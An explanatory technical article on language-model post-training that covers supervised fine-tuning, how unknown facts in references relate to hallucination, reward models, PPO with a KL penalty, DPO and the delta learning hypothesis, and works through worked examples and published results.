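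The cost is that the same writers cover fewer prompts. Suppose a developer can afford $N$ written answers and collects $n$ for each prompt. Let $\sigma_p^2$ be the variance of the average loss from one prompt to another, and $\sigma_w^2$ the variance between answers to the same prompt. The variance of the estimated loss over all prompts and writers is then

$$\frac{n\,\sigma_p^2 + \sigma_w^2}{N},$$

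which is smallest when $n = 1$. If the two variances are equal, five references per prompt make it three times as large. So when writing is the main expense and new prompts are easy to find, it makes sense to collect one reference for each. Five references for every one of Llama 2's examples would have meant 137,700 written answers.

This reasoning does not apply to scoring a single answer, because there are no other prompts to average over. Even then, the gain from using more references can be small. In Chang and colleagues' test of BLEU, five strong references did only slightly better than one.

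Goldberg describes another way to avoid penalising a good paraphrase. The model writes its own answer, and a second model checks whether it means the same as the reference. The result no longer depends on the reference's wording, but it still depends on its content, so a different poem about the elements would fail.

More references also don't tell the model which of them is best, because the loss gives them all the same weight.

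### Facts that the writer knows and the model does not

People write reference answers from what they know or can look up, which differs from what the model learned in pretraining. Leo Gao described the consequence in *Behavior Cloning Is Miscalibrated* (2021). (Behaviour cloning is the general name for training a system to imitate demonstrations, as SFT does.)

Write $h$ for something that the writer knows and the model does not, and $\mu(y \mid x, h)$ for the probability that a writer who knows $h$ gives answer $y$. The lowest average loss that a model can reach without knowing $h$ comes from

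$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \sum_h P(h \mid x)\, \mu(y \mid x, h).$$

Drawing an answer from this distribution is the same as guessing $h$ and then writing as confidently as someone who knew it.

Suppose the question is what year a little-known academic was born, and the writers all know the year and state it plainly. The model can only narrow it down to 20 equally likely years, so its average loss is lowest, at $\ln 20$ or 3.00 nats, when it gives each year a probability of 5%. It will then state a year plainly and be wrong 19 times out of 20. If it moved half of its probability to "I don't know", its loss would rise by 0.69 nats, because none of the writers gave that answer.

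If the model knows more than the person who wrote the reference answer, imitation trains it to answer as if it knew no more than the writer. Gao considers this less dangerous than the reverse, where the writer knows more than the model, though it could make a model look less capable than it is.

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in a 2023 talk. According to The Decoder, a news site about AI, he compared a pretrained model to a network of stored facts and fine-tuning to learning how to turn those facts into answers. If the model already has the fact that *Star Wars* is science fiction, an example with that answer teaches it to report facts it has stored. If it doesn't have the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, an example with the correct answer, "Solo", teaches it to answer whether or not it has the fact.

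Schulman predicted that the problem would be worse for small models trained on ChatGPT's answers, because ChatGPT has learned many facts that they haven't. Goldberg adds that such a model may learn to answer "I don't know" to questions that it could answer but ChatGPT couldn't.

Goldberg limits the argument to questions that the model must answer from its own knowledge. It doesn't apply to summarising a text in the prompt or writing a story. For factual questions, he concludes that developers "must use RL", because they cannot tell which facts the model already has.

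In the comments under Goldberg's note, one reader objected by asking how training on true answers could teach a model to say false things. Goldberg had already written in the note that the model may just memorise the true answer, which does no harm, but that if it generalises, it learns to produce an answer without having the fact. Another reader argued that fine-tuning all of a model's parameters would add the fact to its knowledge, just as pretraining does. A third pointed to a chart in the InstructGPT paper in which the SFT models made things up less often than both the pretrained models and those trained with RLHF. That is a fair challenge to the simple story that SFT causes false statements and RLHF cures them. But the chart compares whole training recipes, so it can't show the effect of unknown facts in the references.

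### A test with known and unknown facts

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. They used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short factual questions built from the database Wikidata, such as "Where is Paris located?"

First, they estimated which answers the model already knew. They put each question to it with 10 different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they took one answer at temperature 0 and 16 answers at temperature 0.5, and sorted the questions into four categories:

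- HighlyKnown (24% of questions): the answer at temperature 0 was always correct.
- MaybeKnown (23%): it was correct for some sets of examples but not for others.
- WeaklyKnown (17%): it was never correct, but at least one of the answers at temperature 0.5 was.
- Unknown (36%): no answer was ever correct.

They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different mixes of categories, and tested it on new questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and after 50 passes, when the model had learned every training example.

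| Fine-tuned only on | All questions, at peak | All questions, 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, at peak | HighlyKnown questions, 50 passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 | 40.0 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 | 43.2 | 98.4 | 97.5 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 | 35.4 | 95.0 | 73.5 |
| Unknown | 37.5 | 25.8 | 95.6 | 55.8 |
| Natural mix | 43.5 | 41.8 | 98.0 | 95.5 |

After 50 passes of fine-tuning on true answers about facts it hadn't known, the model got only 55.8% of the HighlyKnown questions right, although it had answered these correctly every time before fine-tuning.

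The damage came late because the model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones. When accuracy peaked, the model had learned most of the known examples in a mixed dataset but only a few of the unknown ones, and removing the unknown ones made almost no difference to accuracy at that point. After 50 passes through the data, the model did worse if the data had included unknown examples, and the gap grew with their share of the dataset.

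Across all the mixtures and stages of training, a simple formula accounted for 86% of the variation in accuracy:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u,$$

where $k$ and $u$ are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model had learned so far, as shares of the dataset. So each tenth of the dataset that consisted of newly learned unknown facts went with a loss of about 0.8 points. The same pattern appeared, with smaller coefficients, on types of question that were not in the training data. Learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

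MaybeKnown examples gave the best overall accuracy. They did better than HighlyKnown examples, which were the most familiar to the model, mainly because they helped it with other facts that it only half knew.

The study covers one model and very short answers, and large effects appeared only after long training. Llama 2's developers ran SFT for 2 passes, which would have been too few to do much harm in this experiment. InstructGPT's SFT ran for 16 passes because more passes improved preference ratings. Passes over datasets of different sizes aren't directly comparable, but extra training that makes answers more likeable could also make them less accurate.

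### Why accuracy fell

These results do not quite match Schulman's argument. He predicted that a model would learn to guess when it lacked the relevant knowledge. Gekhman and colleagues mainly found that the model began to give wrong answers to questions it could answer correctly before.

The models guessed with every kind of training data. None of the models in the table got more than 3.2% of the Unknown questions right, and the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts got about 0.6%. Their training data had no examples in which the right response was to decline. Removing unknown facts from the references therefore protects the model's existing knowledge, but doesn't train it to decline questions it can't answer.

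Gekhman and colleagues think that accuracy on known facts fell because the model learned a general habit of answering without drawing on its knowledge. The effect on new types of question supports this explanation. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a different mechanism. After a model learned new facts, the names in those facts became more probable even in unrelated contexts, so they could have displaced correct answers. Both mechanisms may contribute. The same paper notes that most earlier experiments mixed several types of knowledge in training, which makes the causes hard to separate.

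Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, found a pattern closer to what Schulman described. When a fine-tuned model was asked a question outside its knowledge, its wrong answer tended to resemble the responses to unfamiliar examples in its fine-tuning data. On this account, SFT teaches a default response to unfamiliar questions, and developers can choose that default.

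### Can better references avoid the problem?

Kang and colleagues tested this on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, by replacing the answers in the unfamiliar training examples with "I don't know". The resulting model gave that response more often as questions became less familiar.

Gekhman and colleagues did the same with a dataset in which half the facts were unknown. At its peak, the model trained on the original answers answered every question and got 43.0% right. The model trained on the relabelled answers answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. Relabelling therefore reduced wrong answers from 57% to 22% of all questions, and right answers from 43% to 36%. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Relabelling also seemed to prevent the damage from long training, because accuracy on the answered questions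 was still 61.8% after 50 passes.

Stopping fine-tuning early and removing facts the model doesn't know also work, and Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 matched their fine-tuning examples to what the model had learned in pretraining. Developers can estimate what a model knows, at least for short answers, so Goldberg's claim that they must use reinforcement learning is too strong.

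Checking which facts a model already knows takes a lot of computation, though. Gekhman and colleagues ran the model 170 times per question, more than 15 million times in total. The results apply only to that model, and the same references may contain too many unknown facts for another. Gekhman and colleagues leave long answers, which can mix dozens of known and unknown facts, to future work. Answers from a better-informed writer can also make a model less factual. They cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues in which this happened when a model was fine-tuned on answers written with the help of retrieved documents, compared with answers written without them.

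In Schulman's view, SFT can teach a model how to express doubt, and reinforcement learning can teach it when to do so, because the model is scored on its own answers. Goldberg suggests a high reward for a correct answer, a fairly low one for declining and a large penalty for a wrong answer. With rewards of 1, 0 and −3, for example, answering has a higher expected reward than declining only if the model's chance of being right is above 75%. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) use reinforcement learning to train models to decline when they are unsure.

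Reinforcement learning does not automatically have this effect. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, write that the training behind recent gains in reasoning has also made models more prone to hallucination. One possible reason is that if the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a guess never scores worse than "I don't know".

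## How do comparisons between answers supply what reference answers leave out?

A reference answer gives the model one answer that a person wrote. It doesn't show which of its words mattered, which other answers would have been bad, or how good the model's own answers are. Developers can get this information by asking people to compare answers, and can then train on their choices.

### Turning choices into scores

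Stiennon and colleagues started with a model already trained by SFT on Reddit summaries. For each post, they collected summaries from several sources, including the current model, the SFT model and the human reference. They showed labellers two summaries at a time and asked which was better. They released a dataset of 64,832 of these comparisons.

They then trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices. They took a copy of the SFT model and added a small layer that outputs a single number, the score, for a post and a summary. To train it, they needed a rule that connects scores to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If $r(x, y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

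$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human reference summaries averaged 0.

Let $y_w$ be the answer the judge preferred and $y_l$ the one the judge rejected. The reward model, with parameters $\phi$, learns by minimising

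$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\big].$$

In the ibuprofen example, Answer A recommends the dangerous combination and Answer B warns against it. If the reward model scores B 2 points above A, it predicts that a rater will choose B with probability $1/(1 + e^{-2})$, or 0.88. The loss is then $-\ln 0.88$, or 0.13, if the rater chooses B. If the rater chooses A, the loss is 2.13, and the correction to the scores is more than seven times as strong.

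This is a log loss, like the one in SFT, but it measures how well the model predicts choices instead of words. A word affects the loss only by changing which answer people choose. Leaving out "not" would change nearly every rater's choice, while replacing "while" with "when" would change almost none.

The scores can also reflect how much raters disagree. If 88% of raters choose B, the loss is lowest when B scores 2 points above A, and if they split evenly, it is lowest when the scores are equal. In one hard case from Stiennon and colleagues, a woman wrote about her anxiety before shopping for a wedding dress. One summary inaccurately stated that she doubted whether to try on dresses at all. The other was accurate but mentioned only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, so the loss for this pair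 is lowest when the inaccurate summary scores $\ln(4/3)$, or 0.29, above the accurate one.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one score per answer can explain every comparison. If answer B scores 2 points above A, and C scores 1 point above B, the model implies that people prefer C to A 95% of the time. Lambert notes that people's measured preferences may not be this consistent.

### Training the model to score well

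The reward model can now score new answers, including ones that no person has seen. Stiennon and colleagues trained the language model to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_0\big),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the SFT model. This is the same objective that researchers used with similarity rewards, except that the reward model's score replaces the similarity to a reference. Their algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard method of reinforcement learning. The model writes a whole summary and gets a single score for it, minus a penalty of $\beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$. Training then makes summaries with a high total more probable.

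Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It discourages the model from always writing the same kind of answer, and it keeps the answers similar to those in the reward model's training data, because the scores may be meaningless on very different answers. They found that a little training against an earlier reward model's scores improved the summaries, but too much made them worse.

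The objective has an exact solution, which shows how the scores and the SFT model combine:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x, y)/\beta}.$$

Here $Z(x)$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The formula multiplies each answer's SFT probability by a factor that grows with the answer's score.

Model P, from the discussion of likelihood, left out "not" in half of its answers about ibuprofen. Suppose an answer with "not" scores 2 points above one without it. With $\beta = 1$, training multiplies the odds of including "not" by $e^2$, so 88% of answers include it. With $\beta = 0.5$, the share is 98%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the dangerous version almost disappears. Model Q wrote "when" instead of "while" half the time. If both versions get the same score, Q still uses each word half the time after training. The two models had the same SFT loss,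 but this training changes only Model P, which made the dangerous error.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example. A model should learn that half of all people believe a certain misconception, but it shouldn't repeat it in half of its answers on the topic. A model trained to imitate people would repeat the misconception as often as they do, while training on comparisons between answers can make it rarer.

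The KL penalty also measures divergence in the opposite direction from SFT, so a model can stop giving bad answers and incur only a small penalty. Suppose one human answer in 20 is careless. In SFT, the loss grows without limit as the model's probability for those answers approaches zero. Under the KL penalty, a model that has learned to imitate all the answers can drop the careless ones and keep the rest in the same proportions for a penalty of only $\beta$ times $-\ln 0.95$, or about 0.05 nats times $\beta$.

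The exact solution also shows why SFT still matters. If the SFT model gives an answer zero probability, so does the solution, however high the answer scores. And as with similarity rewards, training can't make a very unlikely answer more likely if the model never writes it.

### Learning from the pairs directly

Training against a reward model takes a lot of compute. Reinforcement learning for the 6.7-billion-parameter model took Stiennon and colleagues about 320 GPU-days. Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning.

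DPO works by rearranging the exact solution above to give the score in terms of the model's probabilities:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. Putting the trained model $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

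$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

This is the reward-model loss with an implicit score, $\hat r(x, y) = \beta \log[\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_0(y \mid x)]$, which measures how much more probable an answer has become since SFT. (Papers on DPO call $\pi_0$ the reference model, but it has nothing to do with reference answers.)

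The gradients show how DPO differs from SFT. For a reference answer $y^*$, the SFT gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}} = -\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

so a training step only raises the probability of the reference. For one pair, the DPO gradient is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma\big(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w)\big)\Big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\Big].$$

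The bracketed term raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor in front of it, $\sigma(\hat r(x, y_l) - \hat r(x, y_w))$, is 0.5 at the start of training, when both implicit scores are zero. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer is 2 points ahead and rises to 0.88 when the rejected answer is 2 points ahead, so training concentrates on pairs that the implicit scores rank wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing this factor can cause the language model to degenerate.

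Subtracting one gradient from the other can also pick out the words that matter. Suppose a rater prefers the ibuprofen reference, "You should not take ibuprofen while you are on warfarin", to Answer A, which leaves out "not". Both start with "You should", so the gradients for those words cancel exactly. At the next word, training makes "not" more probable and "take" less probable. The remaining words are nearly the same in both answers, so their gradients should largely cancel too. If the model had assigned "while" and "not" the same probability, SFT on the reference would weight them equally. A pair with no words in common, such as B and A, wouldn't isolate the error.

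DPO controls only the gap between the two answers' log probabilities. The loss is the same whether the preferred answer's log probability rises by 20 nats and the rejected one's doesn't change, or the preferred answer's falls by 5 nats and the rejected one's by 25. Lambert reports that in practice both often fall. The lost probability has to go to other answers, and some researchers think it goes to ones that the training data doesn't cover.

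Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024), in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured what DPO changes. They checked how often a model gave the higher probability to whichever of two answers GPT-4 had scored higher. Two SFT models did so only about 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. Length may be part of the reason, since longer answers tend to have lower probabilities.

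The next table shows what happened when they trained one of these models, based on Mistral 7B, with different values of $\beta$. The last column is the model's length-corrected win rate, in per cent, against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Training | Implicit score ranks pair correctly | Probability ranks pair correctly | Win rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT only | – | 43.5% | 7.6 |
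| DPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | 71.8% | 49.5% | 14.0 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.02$ | 74.6% | 54.4% | 16.1 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.01$ | 75.1% | 60.5% | 16.3 |
| DPO, $\beta = 0.005$ | 76.6% | 70.4% | 12.4 |

The two middle columns can differ because the implicit score measures the change in an answer's log probability from the SFT model. Suppose the SFT model gives the worse answer a log probability 30 nats higher than the better one's. With $\beta = 0.1$, narrowing this gap by 20 nats puts the better answer 2 points ahead on the implicit score, but the worse answer's log probability is still 10 nats higher.

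With a weaker KL penalty, the probabilities ranked more pairs correctly, but the answers eventually got worse. The other model, Tülu 2, did best at $\beta = 0.02$ and degenerated completely at 0.005. Liu and colleagues found that a small $\beta$ led to extreme changes in the probabilities of some tokens, which may explain the instability. So a model can give preferred answers higher probabilities than rejected ones and still write badly.

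### What this adds to reference answers

SFT doesn't give the model any answers labeled as bad. Making a reference answer more probable lowers the total probability of all other answers, but near copies of the reference can also become more probable. For example, training on "You should not take ibuprofen" also makes most of the words in Answer A more probable. A comparison in which a rater rejects Answer A provides a training signal to make that answer less likely.

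People can also compare answers that the model itself has written, and so catch mistakes it makes. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls training off-policy if the answers come from elsewhere and on-policy if the model being trained has just produced them. Off-policy training can teach a model answers that it would rarely write unaided, while on-policy training corrects the model in the situations that its own writing leads to, where SFT provides no examples.

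Raters who compare a model's own answers can see faults that its likelihood on reference answers can hide. A model that writes nonsense 99% of the time can still have a good likelihood, but anyone who reads one of its answers will probably see nonsense. If one answer in ten contains bad advice, a sample of 20 will include at least one such answer 88% of the time, though the rater still has to recognise the advice as bad.

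DPO usually trains on a fixed set of pairs, so it is off-policy in the strict sense even if the SFT model generated both answers. Lambert uses "on-policy" more loosely for preference data that comes from the same family of models and reports that such data is particularly important for effective RLHF.

In a comparison, the rater also judges each answer as a whole. A rater can reject an answer because its second half contradicts its first, or because it never addresses the question, even if each sentence would be fine in another answer. SFT instead adds up a separate loss for every token. However, a single verdict doesn't show what was wrong with the rejected answer, so this has to be inferred from many pairs during training.

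Judging an answer is also often easier than writing one, as the developers of Llama 2 argued. Rafailov and colleagues note that relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, and Stiennon and colleagues expected comparisons to be most useful for tasks where good demonstrations take great skill or time. Learning to judge answers may also be easier for a model than learning to write them, which may partly explain why preference training works.

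But comparisons carry much less information than references. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, while a reference answer can run to hundreds of words. Choosing between two wrong birth years doesn't reveal the right one, and Lambert notes that the preferred answer is often merely the better of the two. This is another reason developers usually start with SFT, which teaches the model to write reasonable answers for people to compare.

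### Do reward models notice small but important changes?

Similarity scores often miss a single word that reverses the meaning. To find out whether reward models do better, Stiennon and colleagues tested them on pairs of summaries in which one was meant to be better. The table shows how often each reward model gave the better version the higher score.

| Better version | Worse version | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
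|---|---|---:|---:|
| Summary with a labeller's improvements | Summary before the edit | 79.4% | 82.8% |
| Original summary | Participants' roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | Same sentences, shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
| Post title | Post title repeated twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference summary of an embarrassing story | Same summary plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

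The first row shows the results for the labellers' minimal edits. Other people preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time, and the larger reward model preferred it almost as often. Both reward models were also very good at detecting swapped roles.

The tests with added or repeated text gave worse results. The last row uses posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller reward model scored the summary with the pointless question higher about two-thirds of the time, perhaps because many other Reddit posts end by asking for advice. The larger model mostly avoided this mistake but was not much better than chance at rejecting a title repeated twice.

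People and the larger reward model also both favoured longer summaries. The paper's appendix groups the labellers' edits by whether they lengthened or shortened the summary, though its totals differ slightly from those in the table. When an edit made the summary longer, people and the reward model each preferred the edited version about 89% of the time. When an edit made it shorter, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time and the reward model 66%.

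Changing "don't" to "still" in the summary about a crush raised the reward model's score by 0.64. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that difference corresponds to a prediction that 65% of people would prefer the edited version. In another post, someone's friend had smashed their phone after seeing a picture of a tarantula. The labeller changed "I lost a good friend" to "I lost a good phone", and the score fell by 0.64, although the labeller was supposed to be improving the summary.

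Training can turn such small differences into large ones. With $\beta = 0.1$, a difference of 0.64 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{6.4}$, or about 600. Training would amplify the mistake about the phone as strongly as the correct judgment about the crush.

The reward models generalised beyond Reddit summaries. On summaries of news articles, which they had never trained on, the larger model agreed with labellers 66.5% of the time, almost as often as labellers agreed with each other (66.9%). Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy on new Reddit pairs by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the reward model raised it by about 1.8.

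### Can two mediocre answers improve a better model?

*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested whether preference data helps simply because the preferred answers are good. If that were the reason, SFT on those answers should work about as well as training on the pairs, and the rejected answers would add little. The study used pairs in which even the preferred answer came from a weaker model than the one being trained.

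They started from UltraFeedback, a public set of model-written answers with quality scores, and removed all answers from models that ranked close to or above Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They then trained two Llama models, either with SFT on the preferred answers or with DPO on the pairs. The figures are averages over eight benchmarks, including tests of knowledge, maths, coding and instruction following.

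| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before training | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| SFT on preferred answers | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

SFT on the preferred answers made both models worse, probably because it trained them to imitate weaker models. DPO made them slightly better using the same preferred answers, so the useful information must have come from the contrast with the rejected answers.

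Geng and colleagues then tested the idea using a countable measure of quality, the number of bold section headings in an answer. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which used 5.9 headings on average.

| Training | Headings in preferred answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average after training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
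| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Supervised fine-tuning on answers with three headings reduced the number of headings the model used towards three. Direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs where the preferred answer had three headings and the other had two raised the number far above any in the data. Reversing the preference lowered it, and training on pairs with equal numbers of headings hardly changed it, so DPO alone didn't cause the increase.

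Training on comparisons can also overshoot what people want. After training to prefer three headings over two, the model turned nearly every word into a heading. A pair of answers with two and three headings shows that three is preferred, but not that 81 is too many, whereas a reference answer shows roughly where to stop. Similarly, if people prefer slightly longer or more polite answers, training on their choices could push a model well past the point they would like, although the KL penalty restrains this.

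To test more general quality, Geng and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a smaller 3B model from the same family answer 50,000 prompts. They then trained the larger model to prefer its own answers to the smaller model's. Its average score rose from 63.9 to 64.3, although it could already write every preferred answer. SFT on its own answers and DPO with the preference reversed both lowered the average, to 62.7 and 63.2 respectively. These differences are small but in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

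A larger experiment used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the Tülu 3 model before preference training. To make their preference data, Tülu 3's developers had GPT-4o score answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters. Geng and colleagues instead paired answers from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and always treated the larger model's answer as better. Training on these pairs raised the average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged only 57.5.

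In 21 datasets built from pairs of Qwen models, a larger difference in quality between the paired answers usually led to better results until it reached about 0.55 points on GPT-4o's scale from 1 to 5, after which the gains levelled off. The quality of the preferred answers also mattered when they were much worse than the model's own. Pairing a 1.5-billion-parameter model with one of 0.5 billion raised the average only to 59.3.

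Training Tülu to prefer answers from the 72-billion-parameter model over those from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter models made it worse. This training made both answers in a pair less probable, which Geng and colleagues suspect is especially harmful when both are much better than what the model can write. DPO then lowers the probability of good answers, whereas SFT on strong answers helped.

A simplified mathematical model shows how two weak teachers can improve a stronger student. It represents the student and both teachers as directions in a high-dimensional space, where directions closer to the true one are more accurate. Suppose the student's cosine with the true direction is 0.6, the better teacher's is 0.3 and the worse teacher's is 0.1. Imitating either teacher would pull the student away from the true direction. But subtracting the worse teacher's direction from the better one's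 leaves a component of $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ towards the true direction.

The subtraction also leaves some of the teachers' errors, which could reinforce the student's own. Geng and colleagues prove that this rarely happens when there are many dimensions, because unrelated errors are then nearly at right angles. The student improves with high probability if training stops before it learns too many of the teachers' errors. The proof covers a simple yes-or-no classifier, so it only suggests why the method works for language models.

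These experiments support the claim that comparing a preferred answer with a rejected one provides information that the preferred answer alone does not. They don't show how much human preferences add, because language models wrote the pairs, and the labels came from GPT-4, model size or a count of headings. Of the benchmarks used to measure the results, only AlpacaEval 2 compared open-ended answers, and it used GPT-4 as the judge. SFT was also at a disadvantage in the experiments with weak answers, because its reference answers were worse than what the model could already write.

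Developers have nevertheless adopted similar methods. Lambert reports that the teams behind Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, two open models from 2025, independently chose to take preferred answers from a Qwen 3 model with 32 billion parameters and rejected answers from one with 0.6 billion.

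## How much of the gap has preference training closed in experiments?

To measure how much of the gap preference training closes, researchers train a model with SFT, train a copy of it further on preference data, and ask judges to compare the two models' answers. In the main early studies, from 2020 to 2022, human judges clearly preferred the copy's answers. But the copy often had other advantages, such as longer answers or a larger budget for data. Later studies have relied much more on language models as judges.

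### Summaries that people preferred to the references

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers compare models' summaries of Reddit posts with the posters' own summaries. A supervised model with about 13 billion parameters, trained to imitate the posters' summaries, won 43% of these comparisons. After training on human feedback, a model a tenth of that size won 61%, and one with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

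The figures of 61% and 43% come from separate comparisons with the references, but the Bradley–Terry model gives a rough estimate of how the two models would compare head to head. The smaller model's odds of beating a reference are 0.61/0.39, or 1.56, and the larger model's are 0.43/0.57, or 0.75. Dividing the smaller model's odds by the larger model's gives 2.07, so the smaller model would win about 67% of the time.

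Labellers also rated the summaries from 1 to 7. They gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries, compared with 20% for the supervised model of the same size and 23% for the references. The feedback models improved on accuracy, coherence and, most of all, coverage, which is how much of the post's important information the summary includes.

At temperature 0, the setting for these evaluations, the feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models. So people preferred the summaries that were slightly less similar to the references.

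The improvement carried over to news articles, although the feedback models had been trained only on Reddit posts. The table shows labellers' average ratings for four models with 6.7 billion parameters.

| Training after pretraining | Average length (characters) | Overall quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| None, with example summaries in the prompt | 142 | 4.60 |
| SFT on Reddit summaries | 127 | 4.41 |
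| SFT on Reddit summaries, then human feedback | 175 | 5.25 |
| SFT on news summaries | 300 | 5.40 |

The model trained only with SFT on Reddit summaries did slightly worse on news than the pretrained model. Adding training on feedback raised its rating by 0.84, almost to that of the model trained on news summaries.

### How much of the improvement came from length?

The feedback models wrote longer summaries than the supervised models, and labellers tended to prefer longer ones. To separate the two effects, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a formula to the labellers' choices. In the notation used here, the probability that labellers prefer a summary from model $i$ to one from model $j$ is

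$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma\big(a_i - a_j + b \log(L_i / L_j)\big),$$

where $L_i$ and $L_j$ are the lengths of the two summaries, $b$ is the effect of length, and $a_i$ and $a_j$ measure how much labellers like each model's summaries apart from their length. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives a length-controlled win rate.

Correcting for length lowered the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's win rate against the references from about 70% to about 65%. Length explained about a third of the gap between that model and the supervised model of the same size.

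Length appears to account for a similar share of the improvement in the news ratings. The feedback model's summaries were on average 48 characters longer than those of the supervised model, which had only SFT on Reddit. An extra 100 characters was associated with a rating 0.38 points higher for the supervised model's summaries and 0.87 points higher for the feedback model's. At those rates, 48 characters would account for 0.18 to 0.42 points of the 0.84-point improvement, or between a fifth and a half.

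The correction for length may understate the benefit of preference training. A longer summary can include more of what matters, and coverage was where the feedback models improved most. If labellers liked a summary because it mentioned one more important fact, the correction may wrongly attribute some of that benefit to length. But a developer who wants longer summaries could simply choose longer references for SFT, so the part of the improvement that comes from length is weak evidence that developers need preference data.

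### Doing better than paid demonstrators

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) is a harder test because its demonstrations came from people recruited to provide them, whereas the Reddit users whose summaries served as references weren't trying to teach a model. The WebGPT model answered questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five" by searching the web in a text-only browser, collecting quotations and writing an answer that cited them.

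They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model answers. They used the demonstrations for SFT and about 16,000 of the comparisons to train a reward model. They then used the reward model both as the reward in reinforcement learning and to pick the best of 64 answers from the SFT model. The table gives the results for models with 175 billion parameters. People judged all the comparisons.

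| System | Compared with | How often people preferred the system |
|---|---|---:|
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | SFT alone | 58% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | SFT alone | 68% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | Human demonstrators | 56% |
| SFT, best of 64 answers | Highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

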